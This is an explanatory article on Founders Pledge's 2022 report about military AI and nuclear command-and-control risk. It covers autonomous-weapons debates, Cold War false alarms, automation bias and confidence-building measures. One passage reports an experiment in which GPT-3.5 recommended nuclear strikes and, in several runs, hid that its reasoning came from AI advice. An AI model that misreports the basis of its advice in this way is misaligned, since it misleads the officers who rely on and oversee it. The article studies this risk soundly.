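# Founders Pledge's case for philanthropy on military AI and nuclear command-and-control risk

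## Military AI, nuclear command and the donor debate before 2022

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer drones, sort intelligence and suggest targets, and the same techniques could enter the systems that warn a government of nuclear attack. In May 2022 Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the nonprofit Founders Pledge, published *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, a report for donors. Ruhl argued that military AI could make war between great powers, including nuclear war, more likely, and that the problem attracted little money for its size. He advised donors to fund research on these dangers, along with confidence-building measures. These are steps short of a binding treaty, such as sharing information or agreeing on rules of conduct, that lower the chance of war by mistake. His approach differed somewhat from that of the better-known campaign to ban "killer robots"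 by treaty.

According to its *Our story* page, Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a network of European technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. Its members promise to give away part of what they earn when they sell their companies or shares, or part of their present wealth if they have already sold. In return, Founders Pledge gives them research and advice on where to donate. Membership is free. As of October 2026, it counted more than 2,300 members in over 50 countries, $13.6 billion in pledges and $2 billion already passed on to charities. It therefore writes for people who have or expect a good deal of money and mostly know little about nuclear strategy.

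Ruhl knew more about the subject. According to Founders Pledge's *Christian Ruhl* profile, he had written a master's dissertation at Cambridge on Cold War nuclear strategy, and had come to Founders Pledge from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank, only six months before the report came out. He later managed the organisation's fund for global catastrophic risks. In June 2025 he left for Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, where he works on biosecurity.

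### How a cause report ranks problems

A report like Ruhl's is meant to steer donations. Researchers at Founders Pledge start with a problem and then look for charities working on it, which spares them from reviewing every charity in a field. Each report takes two to six months, according to Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity*. The researchers choose among problems using three tests, which *Our methodology* calls scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale, which other donors call importance, is how much harm the problem does or how many lives it affects. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem receives relative to its size, and tractability is whether anyone has a proven or plausible way of making progress.

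Neglectedness, the least intuitive of the three, is easier to see by comparing two diseases. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis, but research on it receives about a hundred times as much money, $80 billion a year against $800 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. If every doubling of a field's budget cuts deaths by the same percentage, the value of the next dollar is proportional to deaths divided by current spending. Counting tuberculosis deaths as 1 and spending in billions, that gives 1/0.8 = 1.25 for tuberculosis and 8/80 = 0.1 for cancer, so the next dollar does 12.5 times as much good in tuberculosis research.

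The calculation assumes that both fields are equally tractable, meaning that money would achieve as much in one as in the other. A field may have little funding because donors have overlooked it or because private money can do little there. The second possibility is a concern for any problem that defence ministries have most of the power to address.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and communication links a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. AI could be introduced at every stage of this process.

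| Link | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch and radars follow the missile | Finding launches in large volumes of data |
| Warning assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean a real attack | Merging data from many sensors and estimating the probability of attack |
| Advice to the leader | Commanders describe the attack and the possible responses | Summarising events, predicting the enemy's next move, ranking options |
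| Decision | The leader orders a strike or holds back | Software that takes over the choice itself |
| Order | A coded message goes out and the forces check that it is genuine | Routing messages around damaged links, detecting intruders in the network |
| Forces | Crews launch from silos, submarines or aircraft | Navigation, targeting, uncrewed vehicles that carry warheads |

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and once officers have assessed the warning, the leader may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Each stage of the warning process relies on information from the one before it, so a false warning can look much like a true one when it reaches the leader.

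The systems in the right-hand column differ considerably in how much human control they remove. The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* entry defines an autonomous weapon system as one that chooses and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Such weapons predate modern machine learning by decades. One example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which fires at incoming missiles by itself. Some writers therefore use a narrower category. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) covers only lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions.

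A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions to a commander, who remains free to ignore it. Most of the plausible uses of AI in the first three links are of this kind. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which summarizes Ruhl's work for donors, counts early-warning and decision-support systems as military AI alongside autonomous weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons could leave all of these systems in place because they use no force themselves.

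If nuclear launch were fully automated, a machine would issue the order and no person could withhold it. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership, though by most accounts a small duty crew still had to carry out the last step. Few people defend full automation. The harder cases are those where a human still decides but relies on what software has selected and ranked.

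AI can also affect nuclear decisions from outside the chain of command. Software that helps a navy find enemy submarines is ordinary surveillance, but it may lead the other side to doubt that its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) lists this loss of "second-strike confidence" among the risks of military AI, along with new vulnerabilities in command and control.

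### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Ruhl posted his report on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and estimates of expected value to decide where money and work do the most good. The debate he joined there had been running since 2017 and was almost entirely about weapons. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, had begun working to restrict such weapons. The more than 5,200 signatories of FLI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) hold that nobody should let a machine decide to take a human life.

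Kyle Bogosian, who posts as kbog and had served in a field artillery unit, thought effective altruists should stay out of such campaigns. He wrote *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* in August 2017, about a week after news that Elon Musk and more than a hundred other experts had asked the United Nations for a ban. Critics feared that states would go to war more readily if they had no soldiers to lose. Bogosian replied that capable machines are also expensive to lose, and that remote-controlled vehicles, which a ban would permit, create the same temptation. He granted that machines react faster and could turn a tense encounter violent sooner. But he argued that an exchange of fire between machines should be easier to settle, because a government can accept money for a destroyed robot but not for dead soldiers. He also saw a benefit in military development, because he expected buyers of machines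 built to kill to demand at least as much safety and reliability as anyone else.

One commenter worried that autonomous weapons, such as insect-sized drones carrying toxins or explosives, could become the cheapest means of mass killing. Bogosian replied that bullets are cheaper, and that new military technologies have seldom shifted the balance between kinds of groups in a predictable direction, because the other side acquires them too. The commenter answered that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomy reduces.

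In a longer essay, *On AI Weapons*, published in November 2019, Bogosian calculated how much more frequent wars would have to become for autonomous weapons to raise the total death toll. Let *c* be the share of a war's dead who are civilians. If machines replace every soldier and nothing else changes, each war kills only *c* times as many people as before, so total deaths rise only if wars become more than 1/*c* times as frequent. If *c* is one half, wars would have to double in number; if it is three quarters, they would have to increase by a third. Bogosian thought both increases unlikely. His value for *c* was rough, since his tally of recent wars ranged from 0.3 per cent in the Falklands to around 80 per cent in Kosovo. He now conceded that escalation problems would probably get worse, and compared the danger to a "flash crash", in which trading programs drive a market down within minutes.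 But flash crashes seldom cause recessions, and he expected few flash firefights to cause wars. He concluded, while acknowledging considerable uncertainty, that autonomous weapons were more likely to do good than harm, and that the neglected danger was a government's use of them against its own people.

The calculation varies the number of wars but holds their size fixed, a weakness that matters for everything Ruhl wrote later. If even one of many additional wars turns nuclear, the number of soldiers saved in all the others is negligible compared with the deaths in that one.

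Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, made that case in November 2020. He was answering a general impression that effective altruists were sceptical. He had not seen the earlier essays when he wrote his post, though it is often read as a reply to Bogosian, and the two men argued directly only in the comments. One of Aguirre's three arguments was that an agreement among rival powers on these weapons would set a precedent and give them practice for governing far more capable AI, and the other two concerned catastrophe itself.

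Aguirre argued that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, by which he meant weapons that let one person directly kill very many people without an army. Guns and tanks do not qualify, because the number they kill grows with the number of people using them. Small drones that find and kill individuals might qualify. He assumed that each drone would cost $100, that half would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost, which comes to $400 per death. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million, and the drones might fit in a shipping container.

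Bogosian objected that a drone at that price flies perhaps 100 metres, that most people at any moment are inside buildings or vehicles, and that the alarm would spread long before a swarm had crossed a city. Later evidence supports Aguirre on price more than on scale. Matt Lerner, the head of research at Founders Pledge, wrote in *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. That is close to the estimate, but these drones kill soldiers one at a time with a whole army behind them, whereas Aguirre's definition required doing without an army.

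Aguirre's argument about escalation has held up better. A commander wants a weapon whose behaviour is predictable. But once the enemy also fields autonomous weapons, it can exploit that predictability, so each side has reason to make its weapons less predictable and faster. Aguirre expected this to lead to encounters that nobody could foresee and that moved too quickly for people to stop.

He then argued that a large nuclear war might kill between 1 and 7 billion people, and that estimates of its probability over the next few decades ranged from about 0.5 to 20 per cent. Raising that probability by a tenth of its value would cause between 500,000 and roughly 150 million expected deaths. Bogosian answered that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. He thought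 an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic, but he accepted that escalation to nuclear war now looked much more important than some of the direct effects he had been counting.

In the same exchange, Bogosian suggested middle values of 4 billion deaths and a 10 per cent probability, which make 400 million expected deaths. With those values, a relative increase of less than 0.2 per cent in the risk of nuclear war would cancel all 650,000 lives saved. The dispute therefore depends on whether military AI raises or lowers that risk, and neither man had evidence to settle it. Bogosian had argued that the risk might fall, because a state that cannot count on slow human reactions may hesitate before a surprise attack. He also said that predictions about new military technology have a poor record and that someone should examine the escalation arguments closely.

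Aguirre had explicitly excluded AI that helps people with strategy or with identifying targets. This left out most uses of AI in the early links of the nuclear chain, and Ruhl's report included them.

Ruhl could also build on the *Great power conflict report* by his own organisation, Founders Pledge, which had put the chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War or larger at about one in three over the next hundred years. The figure combines three models and depends on the subjective weights given to each: a historical rate of two major wars a century, a statistical model in which a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and a model in which the risk has been considerably lower since 1945. The report found that most of the long-term danger came from failures of international cooperation and from emerging technologies such as advanced AI. It also found that donors supported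 nuclear issues more generously than emerging technologies and largely neglected Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from rival states. It encouraged donors to fund research and diplomacy on emerging technologies.

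## The 2022 report: how military AI could lead to nuclear war

Founders Pledge called autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" because they could make disasters that were already possible more likely, above all a great power war that turns nuclear. On this view, they are dangerous even if no drone swarm ever kills enough people to count as a catastrophe in itself. Ruhl named four ways military AI more broadly could have this effect. It speeds up decisions. It encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even against other evidence. It makes systems more complex, and so more prone to accidents and escalation. It could also draw states into a military competition that weakens AI safety.

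For nuclear war by mistake, a rough product shows where these act:

mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × share of alarms that officers believe × share of believed alarms that end in a launch order

Complexity would cause more false alarms, and automation bias would lead officers to believe a larger share of them. Haste would increase the share of believed alarms that officers act on, since nobody would have time to check. Competition could worsen all three problems, because a state in a hurry tests its systems less. But good software could also reduce all three, and one of Ruhl's readers thought it probably would.

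### Faster decisions and the flash war

A flash war is escalation between automated systems that runs faster than people can understand or stop it. Bogosian compared it to a stock-market flash crash. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, made the same comparison when he spoke to the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. If one side automates to react sooner, the other has to go faster to keep up. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that flash crashes happened in a tightly regulated market, where software should be easier to predict than in combat against an enemy trying to confuse it.

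Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre wants similar "circuit breakers" for military systems, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed him. But two states at war have no higher authority that can stop both at once.

A commenter on the EA Forum accepted that flash wars could happen but doubted that they could be nuclear. The commenter argued that automation speeds up a fight only where decisions are slower than the weapons, as in cyber attacks, lasers, propaganda battles and short-range combat. A nuclear missile takes time to arrive, and the defender gains little by responding faster than the attacker's weapons require. If the attack is limited, the defender wants to delay escalation and protect its forces. If the attacker is trying to disable the whole arsenal, it will have mobilised on a huge scale beforehand, and the defender's main option is to retaliate with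 whatever survives. A quick reaction might get bombers off the ground or prepare missile defences, but it also makes the defender more likely to act on a false alarm. The commenter allowed one exception, a country that became extremely good at stealth, deception and disabling many targets at once.

From this, the commenter concluded that some automation would make nuclear war less likely. More sensors, and software that combines their data and directs officers' attention, would expose false alarms sooner and leave more time to decide. But handing the launch decision itself to a machine would amount to a decision to attack, and no state would want to switch such a system on until it was confident that an attack was under way.

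Ruhl conceded the distinction between the speed of weapons and the speed of decisions, and agreed that AI could allow more time for decisions and make early warning more reliable. But he did not think these benefits would come by default, since they depended on what states chose to build and whether they could trust their rivals to do the same. He also argued that a flash war could cause a slower one. In a fast exchange of cyber attacks, an intrusion might accidentally spread into part of a state's nuclear command system, and the state could mistake this for an attempt to blind it before a first strike. He said he should have spelled this out in the report.

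His answer is good, but it changes the claim. In this version, the leader can take the full ten minutes to make the nuclear decision and still get it wrong by misreading the purpose of the intrusion. Better missile sensors would help somewhat by showing that nothing had been launched, but they could not show what the other side was about to do.

How much a state gains by waiting also depends on how much of its arsenal it expects to survive an attack. According to Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the Soviet military assumed in one document that only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States (*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025). A government that believes this can wait. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise concludes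 that the effect of AI will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities. The commenter's argument is therefore strong for states with secure arsenals and weaker for a state that fears losing nearly all its weapons in the first half hour.

Different parts of a military decision can also speed up by different amounts. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who once operated Tomahawk missiles and the Navy's AEGIS missile defence system, made this point to a meeting of Nobel laureates in 2026. Software may find evidence about a target faster without shortening the time an officer spends considering it. Armed forces decide whether to use the minutes they save for deliberation or for striking sooner.

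### Three near misses

The commenter drew on three Cold War incidents in which better information would, in his or her view, have removed the danger.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on board, is widely credited with opposing the use of its nuclear torpedo. If the crew had known that the charges were only signals, the commenter argued, they would have had nothing to debate. That is probably true, but the crew was submerged and out of contact with Moscow, and it is hard to learn an adversary's intentions from a sensor. The crew also had custody of the torpedo, which Podvig notes was Soviet practice at the time, and devices that physically block unauthorised use came much later.

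In November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, showed a massive Soviet attack because software simulating one had entered the live warning system. The Arms Control Association recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told of 2,200 missiles and was one minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned the alarm was false. Podvig connects the night-time call to Brzezinski with a different false alarm, in June 1980. The commenter pointed out that satellites contradicted the simulation. A system that automatically compared its sources would have reported a fault in the warning network rather than an attack.

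The Soviet Union had a similar accident. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing his equipment to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed missiles coming from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

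The best-known incident involved Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet satellite command centre on 26 September 1983. A computer reported several missile launches from the United States. His crew found no malfunction in the equipment, but they could not see the launches on the visual feed. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a surprise attack unlikely, did not believe the Americans would start with a handful of missiles, and knew the system was new and unreliable. Investigators later found that the system's software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

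Podvig thinks the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alert from Moscow, is somewhat exaggerated. The alarm apparently went up the whole chain automatically, and officers higher up would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they had believed it, the most they could have obtained from the leadership was a "preliminary command", which connects the launch system but launches nothing. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

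This supports the commenter, since the safeguard was a procedure built around waiting. It may be less dependable today. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable warning of a missile attack, although Podvig suspects the basic procedure has not changed. NORAD, by contrast, in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and treated positive signs from any two as strong evidence of an attack. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already point towards war, so one false sensor reading could be enough to supply the second sign. Adding sensors to such a system makes it safer only if the rules also require the sensors to agree.

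### Thirty-three minutes in June 1980

On 3 June 1980, less than seven months after the simulated attack, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm at American command centres. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig reconstructed the incident from declassified documents. The official accounts disagree in places, so the times are approximate. Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

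| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD declares that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | The display clears; crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
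| 02:39 | The Pentagon opens a conference call between the command centres |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a "threat assessment conference" |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

SAC and the Pentagon had direct data from the satellites and radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles, and these data showed no attack. Software that compared the data with the display could have reported a broken link at 02:25. The crews would then have had no reason to run to their aircraft two minutes later. The commenter had this kind of AI in mind, though a far simpler program might have been enough.

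An AI could also have made things worse. If the screen had shown an AI's assessment that an attack was likely, based on hundreds of indicators, instead of a count of missiles, the call from NORAD at 02:28 might not have settled anything. As Podvig points out, the people at the higher centre may not know how such a screen is generated either. The officers took half an hour to dismiss random numbers, and they would probably not have dismissed a plausible assessment any faster.

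Podvig doubts that AI is a special case. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the technology it uses, and that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little. The operators followed their checklists, which didn't cover what to do when nobody trusted the display.

### Automation bias

In June 1980 the officers gave weight to a number on a screen although their other instruments contradicted it. In an undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao tested whether AI advice has this effect. The 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One group had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment, written by Tao, that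 they believed came from a language model trained on military data.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group had a "robust" AI that was right every time, and another had a "brittle" AI that made one glaring mistake. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

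| Group | Human participants who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| Robust AI | 31.4% |
| Brittle AI | 9.1% |

Four good answers were enough to more than triple the rate of nuclear strikes, and a single bad one cancelled the effect. The percentages come from only 113 participants, and work out at 3 launches among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44.

Tao also gave the survey to two language models, running each ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the robust AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 never mentioned the advice and described the indicators themselves as alarming, so an officer who asked for its reasons would have been misled. Both models are several generations old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to how current systems would behave.

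The design behind the human result has a large gap, since no group received the same advice from a person. Participants may have deferred to a confident expert, in which case the effect is not specific to machines. Most of them (68 per cent) also reported no relevant expertise, and they knew that no one would die, so real commanders might be more careful. But commanders would also be under far more stress, and they might have trusted their system for years. Tao thinks the true effect could be larger or smaller than the one measured.

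Even so, if AI advice multiplied the share of false alarms that officers believe by about 3.6, as it did in the experiment (from 8.8 to 31.4 per cent), the commenter's improved sensors would have to cut the number of false alarms by 72 per cent just to keep the risk from rising. Better sensors might well achieve that, but fewer false alarms would also mean longer runs of correct output, which made Tao's participants more trusting.

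Tao recommends letting operators experience a serious failure in training, but the record from 1980 is less encouraging. After the false alarm of 3 June, NORAD put its computers back into the faulty configuration to find the error, and on 6 June SAC's display showed 2,000 incoming missiles. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines, although its officers had strong reason to suspect the display. They may not have believed it, since starting engines is a reversible precaution, but their response suggests that operators can follow a procedure written for a surprise attack despite what they learned three days earlier.

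Training and doctrine make some difference. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS and finds that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways, depending on their rules and training, but that mishaps remain possible when operators are under stress. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is less hopeful. It argues that the bias is strongest in the conditions that make autonomy attractive, such as when communications are cut or decisions must be fast. Nuclear warning involves such conditions, and real attacks are so rare that an officer could serve an entire career without learning how the system behaves in one.

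### Complexity and accidents

To test its communication circuits, NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. In June 1980, a 47-cent chip failed and put the digit 2 into the message at random. Engineers had added the message to monitor the network, but it also created a new way for the network to fail.

Sociologists call such events "normal accidents" because some failures in a complex system with tightly linked parts will combine in ways nobody planned for. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, apply the idea to AI in nuclear command. Adding automation, even as a safeguard, can increase the overall risk by making a system harder to understand.

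Language models also defer to AI advice, so if several read each other's output in a chain, they might pass along one early mistake. An officer would then see several systems that appeared to agree independently. Tao therefore recommends running the models separately, with different training data. The CSET researcher made a similar suggestion for military planning, which was to have ten or more models each challenge the humans' assumptions, because a single model that sounds fluent and objective could skew the discussion.

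Earlier command systems also withstood many errors. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 first-level conferences a year about possible missile launches, of which fewer than 100 a year concerned a potential threat to North America. Faulty computers or communications sent out false information another two or three times a year. None of these events led to the highest-level conference, which includes the president. More complexity would therefore have to add many false alarms, or much more convincing ones, to noticeably change the odds of nuclear war. With AI, more convincing false alarms seem the greater worry, because its errors may not look like errors.

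### Competition and safety

The argument about competition is less direct. If a state fears that its rival will field military AI first, it has a reason to cut testing, which gives the rival the same reason. Both end up with less reliable systems than they wanted. Ruhl also worried that governments used to cutting corners on military AI might do the same with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can.

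Some later work supports the first part. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in how the United States assesses the risks of large AI models for defence. It argues that these models should have to meet established risk thresholds, as other safety-critical military systems do. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns of an arms race that makes conflict between major powers easier to start.

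Scharre disputes the term "arms race". According to Rodriguez, Scharre estimates that AI makes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and thinks the real contest is over which armed forces can adopt it successfully. This is a fair objection to claims about spending, but competition over adoption still gives armed forces a reason to hurry. By 2026 the US Secretary of War was calling for AI adoption at "wartime speed", as ARI notes. Such haste is evidence for the first step. It is much less clear whether it leads to unsafe nuclear systems, since armed forces that take risks with drones may still be very cautious with warheads.

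### Where automation ends and autonomy begins

Another commenter, Kevin, pointed out that ship defence guns like the Phalanx already counted as autonomous weapons under Ruhl's definition, and that the US military used them widely. A land mine also explodes without anyone deciding that it should. If engineers slightly improved its rules for when to detonate each year, it is unclear when it would become autonomous.

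Ruhl replied that many existing systems were closer to "automated" than autonomous, but that the distinction mattered less than people thought and had slowed debates at the United Nations for years. He cared about what happens to the international system as more weapons gain more autonomy. He also thought that keeping a human in the loop was less of a solution than many claimed, because operators have biases and work under time pressure.

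This position is reasonable for the argument about nuclear war. The display that misled SAC in 1980 was not autonomous in any sense, and crews still ran to their bombers because of it. The position becomes a problem later, when governments want to agree on limits and have to write down what those limits apply to.

### Drone swarms and six paths to escalation

Maas and colleagues reached a similar view of the priorities in a book chapter they shared on the EA Forum soon after Ruhl's report. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions within a few years, and asked whether swarms of autonomous drones could cause one.

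The report considered mass killing by drone swarms unlikely in the near term. On Aguirre's assumption that half of all drones succeed, killing a million people would take two million drones. The defence analysts Jane's had predicted in 2019 that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. But consumers bought around 5 million drones in 2020 alone, so the report accepted that commercial factories could make enough if they all switched to weapons. The war in Ukraine has since made the Jane's forecast obsolete, and production is a weaker barrier than it looked in 2022, though delivering the drones to their victims is still a serious one. States that want to kill on this scale also already have nuclear weapons, at a comparable price. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million, against Aguirre's $40 million for a swarm that kills 100,000.

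The authors considered AI around nuclear weapons much more dangerous, and described six ways in which it could lead to escalation.

| Pathway | How it could lead to nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Software authorises a launch or picks targets without human supervision |
| Pressure on people | Faster conflict, or only the belief that a rival's AI is fast, rushes leaders |
| Supporting systems | AI fails in a power grid or intelligence network on which nuclear forces depend |
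| False information | Fabricated or distorted reports mislead leaders during a crisis |
| Cyber attack | AI helps an attacker break into nuclear command systems |
| Strategic stability | AI finds hidden submarines and makes a first strike look feasible |

The first of these gets the most attention but is probably the least likely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) reported that two American experts had proposed an AI version of the Soviet Perimeter system. Senior US defence officials rejected the idea, and Maas and colleagues saw few signs that any state wanted it. According to Podvig, even the Soviet leadership never used a fully automatic mode, though it discussed one.

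The cyber pathway matches Ruhl's answer to his critic. Many military networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant for conventional forces can look like an attack on nuclear ones, and the victim may not quickly learn who was responsible. A third country or group could exploit this to set two nuclear powers against each other. The report's term for this is catalytic escalation.

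Using AI to find submarines is dangerous even without a malfunction or misunderstanding. Cheap underwater drones that could follow a rival's submarines would give that rival reason to fire early in a crisis. The commenter's case for waiting depends on having forces that would survive an attack, and this use of AI threatens those forces most directly.

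## The 2022 report: why the area was called neglected and what donors should fund

Governments and armed forces control most of these paths to nuclear use, so it is not obvious what a private donor could do about them. Ruhl's answer started from the claim that hardly anyone was funding the work that might help. Founders Pledge called the area neglected, though it granted that "killer robots" had caught the public imagination and that prominent organisations were pressing for arms control at the United Nations. It gave three reasons. The largest organisations concentrated on humanitarian harm and much less on strategic threats. The people studying subjects like automation bias and strategic stability were few, and received even less money. The remedy with the most support, a treaty banning killer robots, was not the most tractable one.

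The point about the treaty concerns tractability and bears on neglect only indirectly. If a campaign cannot succeed, the money it receives does nothing for the problem, so the area is more neglected than it looks from its total budget. Someone who expects a treaty to work would count that money and consider the area less neglected.

Founders Pledge also reported that the area had both a shortage of talent and room for more funding. Because of the shortage, a good part of any new money would at first have to go toward training people or drawing them away from other subjects.

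The report advised donors choosing projects to put strategic risks first, including the effects of autonomous systems on nuclear stability. It also advised them to concentrate on the states most likely to develop and use such systems, perhaps starting with talks between two of them, before trying to include every country. This focus suits the aim of preventing nuclear war, because few states have nuclear weapons, but it is less suited to protecting civilians, since cheap autonomous weapons could appear in any civil war.

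These principles led Founders Pledge to favour research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures, but its summary for donors names no organisations to fund.

### Three confidence-building measures

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already listed such measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They offered the measures as ideas to examine and gave the drawbacks of each.

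These measures are modelled on Cold War agreements. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that they might go to war, but neither wanted to do so by accident. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships, gave them ways to announce naval movements, and provided for regular consultation.

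Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. States would agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near each other's forces, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and keep a communication channel open for questions when something went wrong. One possible rule is that an autonomous system never fires first. If every state adopted it, encounters between machines would turn violent only if someone broke the rule or a system malfunctioned.

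Such rules are easier to verify than a ban, because anyone nearby can see how a drone behaves, while an inspector cannot tell from outside whether its software would let it choose its own targets. But the rules fail when states benefit from breaking them. Before the First World War, the law of the sea required a warship to follow certain procedures before it seized or sank a merchant ship. Submarines had to surface to follow them, which exposed them to attack and led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

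Another measure is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals that show how much they do by themselves. If a drone crossed a border, the other side would have some idea whether a person had sent it there. But the markings would be voluntary, so they would help only if states had little to gain from lying. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as autonomous, a problem Kevin raised with Ruhl. Even operators have misunderstood what their own systems could do, and a foreign officer would find it harder. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

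The measure closest to Ruhl's concerns is an agreement among nuclear powers that a human will make every decision to launch. This would rule out a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system. But it could give a state that fears an attack on its leaders more reason to strike early, because the state could no longer count on automatic retaliation if it waited out an ambiguous warning. Most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control, so cheating would do little harm to the other parties, but most signatures would also change little.

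Only governments can adopt these measures, but donors can pay for the research behind them and for Track II dialogues in which experts try out the ideas. The dialogues are cheap. Lerner wrote in his 2026 retrospective for Founders Pledge that the money goes on "coffee, crullers, and conference rooms". CNAS considers such talks low-risk because no participant can commit a government to anything, which also limits how much the talks can achieve. Their value rises if some participants later take government posts.

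### How much money the field receives

The few available figures are small. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $101,187 over 18 months for CNAS to run a working group on confidence-building measures for military AI. The group was to bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. That is about $67,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher.

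Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million a year to programmes of backchannel diplomacy involving the United States. This covers unofficial talks between rival powers on any subject, so the amount for military AI must be smaller. For comparison, Ruhl estimated in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023) that all philanthropic spending on nuclear risk was about $30 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation had begun to withdraw from the field.

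Founders Pledge supplies a good part of the money for dialogues. Its *2025 Impact Report* lists six grants for them, totalling about $930,000. That is 23 per cent of the field's funding if the field receives $4 million, and 93 per cent if it receives $1 million. The higher share is hard to believe, because Founders Pledge calls itself one of the largest funders of these dialogues, not the largest. If one other funder gave as much, the total would be at least $1.86 million and Founders Pledge's share would be no more than half.

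The share also depends on which grants are counted. One grant of $250,000 paid for talks among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are partners rather than rivals. Without it, the share falls to between 17 and 68 per cent. The other five grants paid for talks about nuclear weapons, biosecurity or advanced AI in general, and none was specifically for military AI. On this evidence, the work that Ruhl recommended in 2022 was still short of money three years later, even from Founders Pledge.

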